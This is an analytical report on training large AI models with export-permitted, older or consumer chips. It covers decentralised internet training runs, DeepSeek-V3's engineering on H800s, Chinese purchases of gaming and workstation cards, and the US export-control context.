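Restricted buyers may also own chips from different makers, whose communication software doesn't normally work together. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server with eight Nvidia H200s to one with eight AMD MI325X chips and trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They split each model into a pipeline, with the first part on one make of chip and the rest on the other. The most intensive traffic therefore stayed between chips of the same make and used that maker's software, while only the simpler hand-over between pipeline stages crossed between makes.

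They also divided the layers unevenly so that neither side had to wait for the other. The Nvidia chips took 17 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and the AMD chips took 15. For the smaller model, the split was 16 to 12. The mixed system reached 98 per cent of the all-Nvidia baseline's throughput on the larger model and 94 per cent on the smaller. It had twice as many chips as the baseline, so these figures are presumably per chip. A poor split could have made the mixed system slower than the slower server alone.

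The result is weak evidence about combining good chips with bad ones, because AMD's server by itself reached 97 and 92 per cent of the Nvidia server's throughput. The servers also had very fast network links, and the throughput tests lasted 500 steps. Hu and colleagues mention frequent hangs during development that took a lot of debugging to fix.

### Small models, few sites and recent chips

Most of these experiments are tiny by current standards. The largest Decoupled DiLoCo failure test, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/700 of the estimates for GPT-4. The mixed-chip test took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could do in nine days. None of the DiLoCo experiments described here used more than 16 groups of chips, while a network of gaming-card owners would have thousands.

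Several of the headline figures also come from simulations. Charles and colleagues trained real models but simulated the slow networks, and Google simulated the hardware failures. The four-region run is the main exception among the controlled tests, but Google owns and operates both ends of every link in it. Over the public internet, connections vary in speed and strangers may send faulty or malicious updates. Epoch AI considers these problems solvable with good engineering.

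The experiments test slow links more than old chips. The TPUs date from 2023 and 2024, and Hu and colleagues used Nvidia and AMD chips released in 2024. The groups in Google's mixed-chip test also differed only modestly in speed. An operator could narrow the gap between older and newer chips by using more of the older ones, such as three A100s to match each H100, but none of these studies tested this. The A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which developers increasingly use to train large models quickly, so it falls further behind newer chips in such runs than its 16-bit speed suggests.

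DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites but assumes fast links within each one, which gaming cards lack. By the earlier estimate, eight RTX 4090s in the same room that share the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model spend nearly two-thirds of their time waiting for each other, however rarely they exchange data with other sites. To avoid that, their owner has to either train a model small enough for each card to hold a full copy, about 1.5 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, or compress the traffic between the cards, as Pluralis does.

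## Public runs: models trained on pooled machines

Since late 2024, several groups have trained language models over the public internet on machines with many separate owners. These runs tested DiLoCo and related methods outside a single company's network. They offer limited evidence about older and consumer chips, because contributors to the largest documented runs supplied servers full of current data-centre chips.

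The table lists the main runs. The compute figures for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Outside machines | Contributors' chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 at once | 8 H100s per machine |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion (reinforcement learning only) | no figure | more than 800 in total | mixed, including H100 servers |
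| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | no figure | no figure |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 at once on average | at least 8 B200s per machine |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 60 at once | gaming and workstation cards, L40S |

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds software for distributed training, ran INTELLECT-1 for 42 days in October and November 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how 30 contributors lent servers, each with eight H100s, in up to eight data centres on three continents. The run started with four servers and peaked at 14. Its total compute implies an average of fewer than 50 H100s.

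The servers trained separately for about 38 minutes between exchanges. When all of them were in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds, so the chips spent 96 per cent of their time computing. Adding servers in Europe lengthened the typical exchange to 382 seconds. Adding Asia as well lengthened it to 469 seconds and cut the share of time spent computing to 83 per cent. When four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team had to return to a saved copy of the model.

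INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's first Llama models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which were also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9 per cent. Both beat INTELLECT-1 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, although Meta had released them almost two years earlier. Epoch AI found INTELLECT-1's overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an Alibaba model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming, so it is an imperfect comparison for general ability.

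### Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind as of March 2026. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the B300, because every site had to hold the whole model in memory. The model would have filled the memory of 48 RTX 4090s.

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, paid participants through a blockchain. In each round, a validator program tested whether each participant's changes lowered the model's loss on sample text, and it merged changes from at most 20 participants. At least 70 took part over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes, with uploads of no more than 110 Mbps, about twice the speed of a typical home connection. INTELLECT-1 needed several minutes per exchange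 for a model one-seventh the size. Most of the improvement came from compression, which cut the data sent in each exchange more than 146-fold.

Lidin and colleagues tested several models under the same conditions, without giving them worked examples first. (INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here for that reason.)

| Model | Training | Tokens | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge, school science (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
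|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | internet | 1.0 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience, 40 billion | internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2, 65 billion | one cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, 70 billion | one cluster | 2.0 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

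Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, with a little over half the compute. This result is more modest than it sounds, because Patel and Han's slow estimate for public methods is a 1.9-fold gain a year. At that rate, Covenant's compute should have been equivalent to about three times LLaMA-2-70B's by early 2026. The shortfall could come from the data, the training recipe or the distributed method, and these comparisons can't separate their effects. Lidin and colleagues attribute their model's lower scores on some tests to data and recipe.

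Consilience 40B, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network with approved participants and the DeMo method, did much worse. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options. Lidin and colleagues tested the checkpoint from the model's first run and do not record which chips that run used.

### INTELLECT-2

In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outsiders did only the part of the work that is easiest to spread across machines. The run started from Alibaba's finished reasoning model QwQ-32B and continued its reinforcement learning for about two weeks. A trusted central cluster updated the model, and relay servers sent each new version to the outside machines, which generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems. Validators then checked that each machine had used the right model before the cluster learned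 from its attempts.

Each new version of the model had 62 gigabytes of parameters and took 14 minutes on average to send out. During that time the machines kept working with an older version. The outside machines did about four times as much computing as the cluster. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using versions up to four steps old didn't slow learning. The final model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 64.8 to 64.9 per cent on the 2025 one.

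According to Jaghouar and colleagues, consumer cards can do the work assigned to outside contributors. But they don't report how many chips contributors used, and the only contributor hardware they name is servers full of H100s. At the precision they used, the parameters alone fill most of the memory of three RTX 4090s, so someone with a single gaming card could not have taken part without splitting the model with others. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

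### Pluralis-8B: a run on consumer cards

Consumer cards did a large share of the computing for Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis Research trained over 40 days in May and June 2026. Pluralis had already trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers in 2025. For the 2026 run, it barred data-centre chips from outside contributors, except for the L40S, the server version of the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Of the 330 contributed machines, 55 per cent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, 22 per cent had an L40S and the rest had workstation cards.

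Few of these machines were ordinary home computers. Contributors needed at least 80 gigabytes of system memory, and the median machine had 504, far more than a gaming PC. They also needed a download connection of at least 200 Mbps. By late June the L40S was the most common card, at 35 per cent of the machines online, and the two gaming cards together had fallen to 40 per cent.

Pluralis split the model into a pipeline of seven stages and used its 100-fold compression between them. Several machines held copies of each stage, and every 20 steps 5 per cent of the parameters were averaged, a job only Pluralis's machines did. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, plus four machines at each of the five middle stages. In total it ran 44 machines, and contributors ran about 60. The first and last stages accounted for 30 per cent of the total nominal speed. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages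 were about as fast as the contributors', the company supplied nearly half of the total speed.

Together, the cards had the nominal speed of about 40 H100s. They processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of nominal speed as a conventional H100 cluster, a good result for training over the internet. They delivered as much compute as about 22 H100s running at 40 per cent of nominal speed. At that pace, a run of GPT-4's estimated size would take about 70 years.

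Machines with the shortest delays to the rest of the network processed 98 batches a minute and those with the longest 58, while bandwidth above the 200 Mbps minimum made no difference. L40S cards did more work than RTX PRO 6000s, which are rated 40 per cent faster. However, the machines with short delays were often L40S servers, so Avraham and colleagues caution against attributing the whole decline to delay.

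For the quality comparison, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster. Pluralis-8B's loss stayed close to the reference model's but was slightly worse. The reference run stopped at 27,000 steps, less than half of the full run, and used the same compression between stages. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression itself reduces ability at this size.

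### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI surveyed distributed training over the internet in December 2025, before the results of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. It found that the compute used in these runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. The largest internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around mid-2031.

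Epoch AI expects the technical problems to be solvable, so the forecast next estimates how many machines such networks could gather. One upper limit is based on Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, mostly on home computers. The project peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

Bitcoin suggests a much higher ceiling on how much money a payment scheme can draw from strangers. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, though mining chips themselves can't train AI models. Long (2024) makes a similar argument from electricity use in *Decentralized Training Looms*. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned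 to own by the end of 2024 would draw. Long founded Pluralis and has an interest in the conclusion.

The Folding@home ceiling could be too high or too low. Long puts the project's peak at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of Epoch AI's figure, and counts operations at full precision. A modern gaming card does about four times as many operations per second at the 16-bit precision used in training, but the middle stages of Pluralis-8B ran at only about a fifth of nominal speed. Applying both corrections to Long's figure gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate.

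Epoch AI concludes that internet training could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times its 2025 compute but won't reach the frontier this decade. Its figures support a somewhat stronger case than it makes. It expects the fast growth to last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year a network would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. The network would then reach even the Bitcoin ceiling and stop growing long before 2031, still short of the frontier.

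Growth also seems to have slowed. The largest run grew eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or slightly less than fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate internet training would only keep pace with frontier runs growing fivefold a year.

### The gap after Covenant-72B

The gap between public runs and the frontier may have stopped widening, since Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models under 10^26 FLOP. A run at that limit would use about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The gap in Epoch AI's survey was 1,000-fold. If Vladimir Nesov's higher guess for Claude Fable 5 is right, that model used about 600 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

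If frontier runs stayed at 10^26 FLOP and internet runs kept growing nearly fivefold a year, internet runs would catch up in mid-2029, or around the start of 2028 at their older rate of 20-fold a year. Both dates contradict Epoch AI's forecast, which assumed that frontier runs would keep growing. Volunteers alone would probably fall short of 10^26 FLOP, which is five times the Folding@home ceiling, so a network would need to pay its participants, as Covenant AI did.

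Equal compute would not give public runs equal ability, because the leading companies keep their methods secret. By Ho and colleagues' figures, better algorithms would take about three years to make up for a 200-fold gap in training compute alone, or nearly five if the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year instead of sixfold. Covenant-72B is further behind than that, since it roughly matched a 2023 model that was not the best even then.

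### One owner instead of many volunteers

The people who join these runs have little in common with a government or a large company that owns all its machines. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) similarly classes Meta's Llama 3, trained on 16,000 H100s, as decentralisation within an organisation and INTELLECT-1 as community-driven. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford to build efficient data centres. A buyer who can't legally get the best chips has less reason to avoid training over the internet.

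A single owner would find the engineering easier. It wouldn't need Covenant's validator or INTELLECT-2's checks for cheating, and it could decide which machines stay online. It could also put the machines close together, which would have helped many of Pluralis's contributors. An organised buyer could therefore probably reach higher efficiency than Pluralis did with the same cards in strangers' machines.

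The ceilings drawn from Folding@home and Bitcoin don't apply to such an owner, because they measure how much hardware strangers will contribute. A state or a company is limited by the number of chips it can buy and power. If a Chinese buyer collected 300,000 RTX PRO 5500s, a number within the range of reported deliveries, and ran them at 24 per cent of nominal speed, the average for Pluralis-8B, they would perform 10^26 operations in under two months. With 60,000 cards, the lowest delivery estimate, this would take about nine months.

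These figures assume that efficiency stays the same at hundreds or thousands of times the scale of the run in which it was measured. Pluralis-8B had about 100 machines online, and Avraham and colleagues chose not to add more to its slowest stage because extra copies of a stage tend to drift apart. An owner with 60,000 cards would have to make each stage larger, or train several copies of the whole model and accept some loss of quality. The owner would also lack the fast links that connected the chips within each server in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

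The runs also leave older data-centre chips almost untested. INTELLECT-1 used H100s that were two years old at most, Covenant-72B used B200s, and Pluralis-8B's contributors brought cards from 2022 or later. None of these projects tested a setup like several thousand A100s in a company's own buildings, which would have faster links and more memory per chip than most of Pluralis's volunteers had.

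## Field reports: how Chinese firms have worked with permitted chips

For years, Chinese AI companies have run permitted chips in large clusters, each with a single owner and a fast network, which the volunteers in public runs did not have. Since October 2022, US export rules have determined which new Nvidia chips these companies can legally buy. The rules changed several times for reasons outside the companies' control, so the period resembles a natural experiment. Each change reduced one property of the chips, and the companies' later models give some idea of how much the reduction mattered. The comparison is rough because the companies also got computing power in other ways, and few disclose which chips they used for which model.

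### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek disclosed more than most firms. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained its 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023. Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or just under two months, and the later stages added about 120,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million. This famous figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Buying the chips would have cost about ten times as much, if the H800's price was close to the H100's.

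DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the usual six operations per active parameter per token. That is about a sixth of outside estimates for GPT-4. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024.

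For AI training, the H800 is weaker than the H100 only in its links to neighbouring chips. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had a narrow problem to solve, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how they solved it.

DeepSeek began by avoiding the traffic between chips that slow links delay most. It trained the model as a pipeline instead of splitting every layer across several chips, and it spread the model's experts (the sub-networks that the model chooses between) over 64 chips in eight servers.

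DeepSeek's model can generate heavy traffic between servers, because each token needs eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and those eight could sit in eight different servers. An H800 can send about 160 gigabytes per second to chips in its own server, but only about 40 over the network to other servers. DeepSeek changed the model so that each token's experts sit in at most four servers. A chip sends one copy of the token to each of those servers over the network, and the receiving chip forwards it to its neighbours over the faster link. In the worst case, this halves the network traffic.

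Even so, exchanging data would have taken about as long as computing. DeepSeek wrote its own scheduling method, DualPipe, which computes on one batch of text while the data from another is in transit. It also reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processor units, about 15 per cent, for handling data traffic and programmed them in Nvidia's low-level instruction language.

The cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day. At DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion operations per token, each chip averaged 385 trillion operations per second, or 39 per cent of its nominal 16-bit speed. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model on H100s. The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek, which did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast, while Meta used 16. Communication and other overheads must have used up some of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic.

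DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that skilled engineers can make up for slower links between otherwise fast chips. It is much weaker evidence about old or slow chips, because the H800s used to train it were about as fast as anything Nvidia sold when DeepSeek could buy them, and newer than most of the world's AI chips at the time.

Better engineering let DeepSeek use its chips well, but the number of chips was a harder limit. Its network was designed for up to 16,384 chips. Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the constraints, but US export controls are the obvious candidate.

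### Older chips and the papers that name their hardware

DeepSeek could in principle have trained V3 on older hardware, since it had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls. At 40 per cent of nominal speed, some 6,300 A100s would have matched the 2,048 H800s. But its A100s were the plug-in version, which has slower links than the standard one, and A100s can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. DeepSeek used the H800s instead, which suggests its engineers didn't consider the older chips a good substitute for a run of this kind. The older cluster may still have been useful for research not included in the $5.6 million.

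*Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (July 2026) deals with the same weakness in the A800, the export version of the A100. It describes an AI agent that adapted DeepSeek V4 Flash, a recent model, to run on these chips. The existing software converted whole blocks of 8-bit parameters to a larger format before using them, and the temporary copies overflowed the chip's memory. The agent found the cause in the error logs and rewrote the operation to convert one small tile at a time, just before multiplying it. The case concerns running a model, not training one, but it suggests that keeping old chips useful is starting to take less human labour, since specialists used to do this kind of work.

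Recent Chinese papers on training large models tend to name Huawei's Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), from China Telecom's AI institute and Huawei, describes a series of models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, trained from start to finish on Ascend clusters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training, the stage after pre-training, for the whole DeepSeek-V4 family on Ascend hardware. No Chinese laboratory seems to have published a technical report on a large model that it pre-trained on gaming or workstation cards. The evidence about those cards comes from journalists and traders.

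### Rebuilt gaming cards

Reports of rebuilt RTX 4090s began in late 2023, mostly as photographs and posts on Chinese forums. Workshops were moving the processor and memory onto new circuit boards. An ordinary gaming card is too thick for a server and blows its hot air into the case. The rebuilt cards use a different cooler, a "blower", which pushes the air out at the back, so eight cards can sit side by side.

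Some workshops also doubled the RTX 4090's memory. The card normally has 12 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, but a board with chips on both sides holds 24, for a total of 48 gigabytes. Two such cards can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits with room to spare, while three ordinary cards barely can. Training the same model would take 24 cards instead of 47. The rebuild does not speed up the links between cards, which still run through the motherboard slot.

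Buyers have tested 48-gigabyte cards, so they almost certainly exist. Claims about later cards are less certain. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* described grey-market RTX 5090s in blower enclosures, some with 80 or even 128 gigabytes of memory. A board for this processor has space for 32 memory chips, and the largest chips in general sale at the time held 3 gigabytes. That allows 96 gigabytes, the amount on Nvidia's own RTX PRO 6000. A 128-gigabyte card would have needed 4-gigabyte chips, so that claim is probably a seller's exaggeration or a mistake.

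No reliable count of rebuilt cards exists, but there is a broader figure for purchases. In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing industry insiders, reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI (summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*). By nominal speed, a card as fast as the RTX 4090D equals about 0.3 H100s and an RTX 5090 about 0.42, so a million cards would equal 300,000 to 420,000 H100s, or fewer if many were cheaper models. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents of dedicated AI chips at the end of 2025.

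Such cards can also be useful one at a time. Zhao and colleagues mention KTransformers, software that runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 on a server costing about $10,000 with a single consumer card. It uses the server's processor and ordinary memory alongside the card and runs at nearly 20 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person but not for a business with many users.

### Why buyers ignored the RTX 6000D

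Nvidia designed the RTX 6000D to fit the 2025 export limits, but it sold badly. It cost about $7,000 in China and had no fast link to other cards. Two people in procurement told the South China Morning Post that demand was weak and the card was expensive for what it did. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a grey-market RTX 5090 was faster and cost about $3,500. If the RTX 6000D's TPP was just under 4,800, matching one H100's nominal speed took about $23,000 of these cards, compared with about $8,300 of grey-market RTX 5090s.

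Buyers also expected better chips. The US government had stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. There was talk of a stronger chip, the B30A, with up to six times the H20's performance at twice the price. Soon after the Post's report, it emerged that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Any one of these reasons could explain the RTX 6000D's weak sales, and they all applied within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to judge from the sales how useful the card was.

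### Orders for the RTX PRO 5500

A year later, the same companies were willing to pay much more for a very similar card. The RTX PRO 5500 came out in September 2026 with the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 6000D. Reuters reported on 20 October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, 60 per cent more than the RTX 6000D cost. According to Stan's summary in The Next Web, two of Reuters' sources attributed the demand to fading hopes of getting more powerful chips and a continuing shortage of computing capacity. Since the hardware had barely changed, the difference in demand mainly reflects how few alternatives the buyers had left.

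Accounts of orders and supply differ considerably. By early November, Chinese orders stood at about 6 million cards. Reuters had reported that Nvidia might fill 5 to 10 per cent of them, and Bloomberg reported about 1 per cent. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) cites the same Bloomberg report for one large buyer's projection that deliveries would total 700,000 by the end of 2027. On 2 December The Information put orders above 10 million. 정's Korean account of that story, *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (2026), reports that Nvidia plans to make 6 million cards over the next one to two years.

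The next table converts the supply figures into H100-equivalents. The nominal-speed column uses an assumed TPP just under 4,800. If the card is as fast as an RTX 5090, the results are almost the same as in the memory-bandwidth column.

| Supply figure | Cards | H100-equivalents, nominal speed | H100-equivalents, memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to China by early 2027 (Bloomberg) | about 60,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 |
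| Deliveries by end of 2027, one buyer's projection (Bloomberg) | 700,000 | 210,000 | 290,000 |
| Most that Nvidia can make worldwide in 2027 (Reuters) | 3 million | 910,000 | 1.25 million |
| Planned production over one to two years (The Information) | 6 million | 1.8 million | 2.5 million |

These figures contradict each other less than they seem to. The 1 per cent covers four months, while Reuters' range has no clear end date. Production of 3 million a year for two years gives 6 million. The 700,000 is 12 per cent of 6 million orders, slightly above Reuters' range. It is still uncertain how much of the production will go to China. The projected 700,000 cards would give Chinese buyers about as much nominal speed as Colossus had in early 2025, while all 6 million would nearly double what China had at the end of 2025.

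The order figures are poor evidence of real demand. Companies that expect a supplier to fill only a tenth of their order have reason to order more than they need, and several may have placed the same order with more than one distributor. At 600 watts each, 10 million cards would draw 6 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

### What the cards are for

Reuters' sources said the companies want the cards mainly for inference. Weimob, the only buyer that has given details of its plans, also intends to use them for inference. The Chinese company, which sells software and marketing services to shops, plans a cluster of about 5,000 cards to generate images and short videos for its customers, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). It intends to rent out spare capacity. At $11,400 each, the cards would cost $57 million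 and provide the nominal speed of about 1,500 H100s.

The RTX PRO 5500 suits image and video models, which usually fit in its memory. The largest language models are harder to serve. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like DeepSeek-V3 can generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user when chips exchange data over standard 400-gigabit network adapters, because each token has to travel to its experts and back in all 61 layers, which takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. With Nvidia's fast links between 72 chips, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. A cluster of RTX PRO 5500s has to use the slower adapters, so although it could serve such a model to many users at once, it could not generate text quickly for any one of them.

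In the December report *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*, Liu cites three people with direct knowledge who said ByteDance and other companies had recently found they could train models by connecting large numbers of desktop chips. 정 writes that the early tests showed the RTX PRO 5500 can pre-train small models, but uses more power and costs more to run.

Neither account gives the size of the models, the number of cards or the speed they reached. The tests are unlikely to have involved many RTX PRO 5500s, since Nvidia had told customers to expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. The companies may have tested a few sample cards, or similar cards they already owned.

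DeepSeek-V3 gives some idea of what larger tests could aim for. The 2,048 H800s that trained it have the same total nominal speed as about 6,800 RTX PRO 5500s, roughly a tenth of the cards that Chinese companies expect by early 2027. At the 39 per cent of nominal speed that DeepSeek reached, 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s would perform the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a little over two months. At the 24 per cent that Pluralis-8B reached, they would take three and a half months. Part of DeepSeek's method would not carry over, because it forwarded tokens over the link between chips in a server, and the RTX PRO 5500 connects to other chips only through its motherboard slot. Without forwarding, a token might have to cross the network eight times instead of four.

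### How far anonymous sources can be trusted

Almost all public information about the RTX PRO 5500 in China comes from unnamed people. The broad outline is fairly well supported, because Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information each had their own sources and all three reported very large orders and a shortage of cards. The dozens of other articles add little, because most repeat one of these three. Stan, for instance, notes that The Next Web had not verified Reuters' report.

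The figures from such sources are less reliable than the general account. A person in purchasing may know what a company ordered without knowing what Nvidia will ship, and one buyer's projection is only a plan. Sources may also have motives for talking. Buyers want a larger share of the supply, and Nvidia, which calls the export curbs outdated, benefits from reports that the curbs don't work.

Claims about technical performance are the weakest, because nobody outside the companies can check them. A claim that a chip "can train" models might mean only that it can train a 1-billion-parameter model at a tenth of the chip's nominal speed. To show more than that, a company would have to publish what DeepSeek did for the H800: the number of chips, the hours, the tokens and a finished model that others can test.

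### Has Washington approved the RTX PRO 5500?

The US government has not publicly confirmed that Nvidia may ship the RTX Pro 5500 to China without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* calls the card fully compliant with US export rules, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) also describes it as meeting them. Exporters normally classify their own products, so this description probably reflects Nvidia's reading of the rules.

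Nvidia's reading depends partly on the card's speed. If Nvidia has throttled the card to a TPP just under 4,800, the card needs neither a licence nor a notice. If the card is as fast as an RTX 5090, Nvidia would have to notify BIS first.

The other issue is the card's purpose. Nvidia sells it for professional desktops, but the largest known customers want it for data centres. This may not matter legally, because the exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets the card. But the separate licence requirement for Chinese supercomputers depends on what the exporter knows, and a supplier with an order from ByteDance for several hundred thousand cards knows where they are going. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second (or half as many at 64 bits) within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,900 cards as fast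 as an RTX 5090 would reach the 32-bit figure. It is unclear whether BIS would apply the rule to such clusters.

### Other sources of Chinese computing power

A strong Chinese model is evidence of what permitted chips can do only if its developer didn't depend on something else. The next table gives rough sizes for the main alternatives and includes the cards for comparison. The first four rows convert chips by nominal speed, and the Ascend figure uses inference performance.

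| Source | What the evidence counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming and workstation cards | over 1 million bought for AI by October 2026 | 300,000–420,000 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 700,000 by end of 2027, one buyer's projection | 210,000–300,000 |
| Licensed data-centre chips | over 879,000 approved, no confirmed deliveries | at most about 1 million |
| Smuggled chips | about 500 in documented cases | 500; 150,000 as a speculative ceiling |
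| Chips rented abroad | no public total | unknown |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C | parts for about 1 million in early 2025 | 600,000 |

**Licensed chips.** BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Almost 580,000 were Nvidia's, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). All four Chinese companies that the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). The table's upper limit assumes that every Nvidia chip was an H200 and every AMD chip an MI325X.

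The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If Chinese companies own few H200s, China's own policy may be as much the cause as US policy. Besides the 2025 order against buying Nvidia chips, Beijing has required state-backed cloud companies to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese makers. Nvidia's spokesperson, asked about the RTX PRO 5500, criticised both Chinese limits on American products and the US controls.

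The documented cases of chip smuggling are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At $30,000 a chip, the two findings total about 500 chips.

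C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that documents mention by name. It also examined Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into South-East Asia from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. That sum would buy about 150,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Nobody has shown that Megaspeed's chips went to China, so this figure shows only how large one channel could have been.

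Chinese companies have developed models on powerful Nvidia chips rented in foreign data centres, according to 정, and until November 2026 they needed no licence to do so. How much computing power they used is unknown, partly because estimates of China's computing power usually count chips inside the country. The new remote-access rule should make later evidence easier to interpret. A cluster of 2,048 H100s has a total TPP of 32 million, nearly three times the rule's threshold, so if a Chinese company wanted to repeat DeepSeek's run on rented chips, the provider would need a licence. The rule may also explain the interest in training on desktop cards, since reports of the tests appeared two weeks after it took effect.

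Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, also saves a developer compute and needs little hardware. The 1,000 worked examples used to train s1-32B came from one of Google's Gemini models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported.

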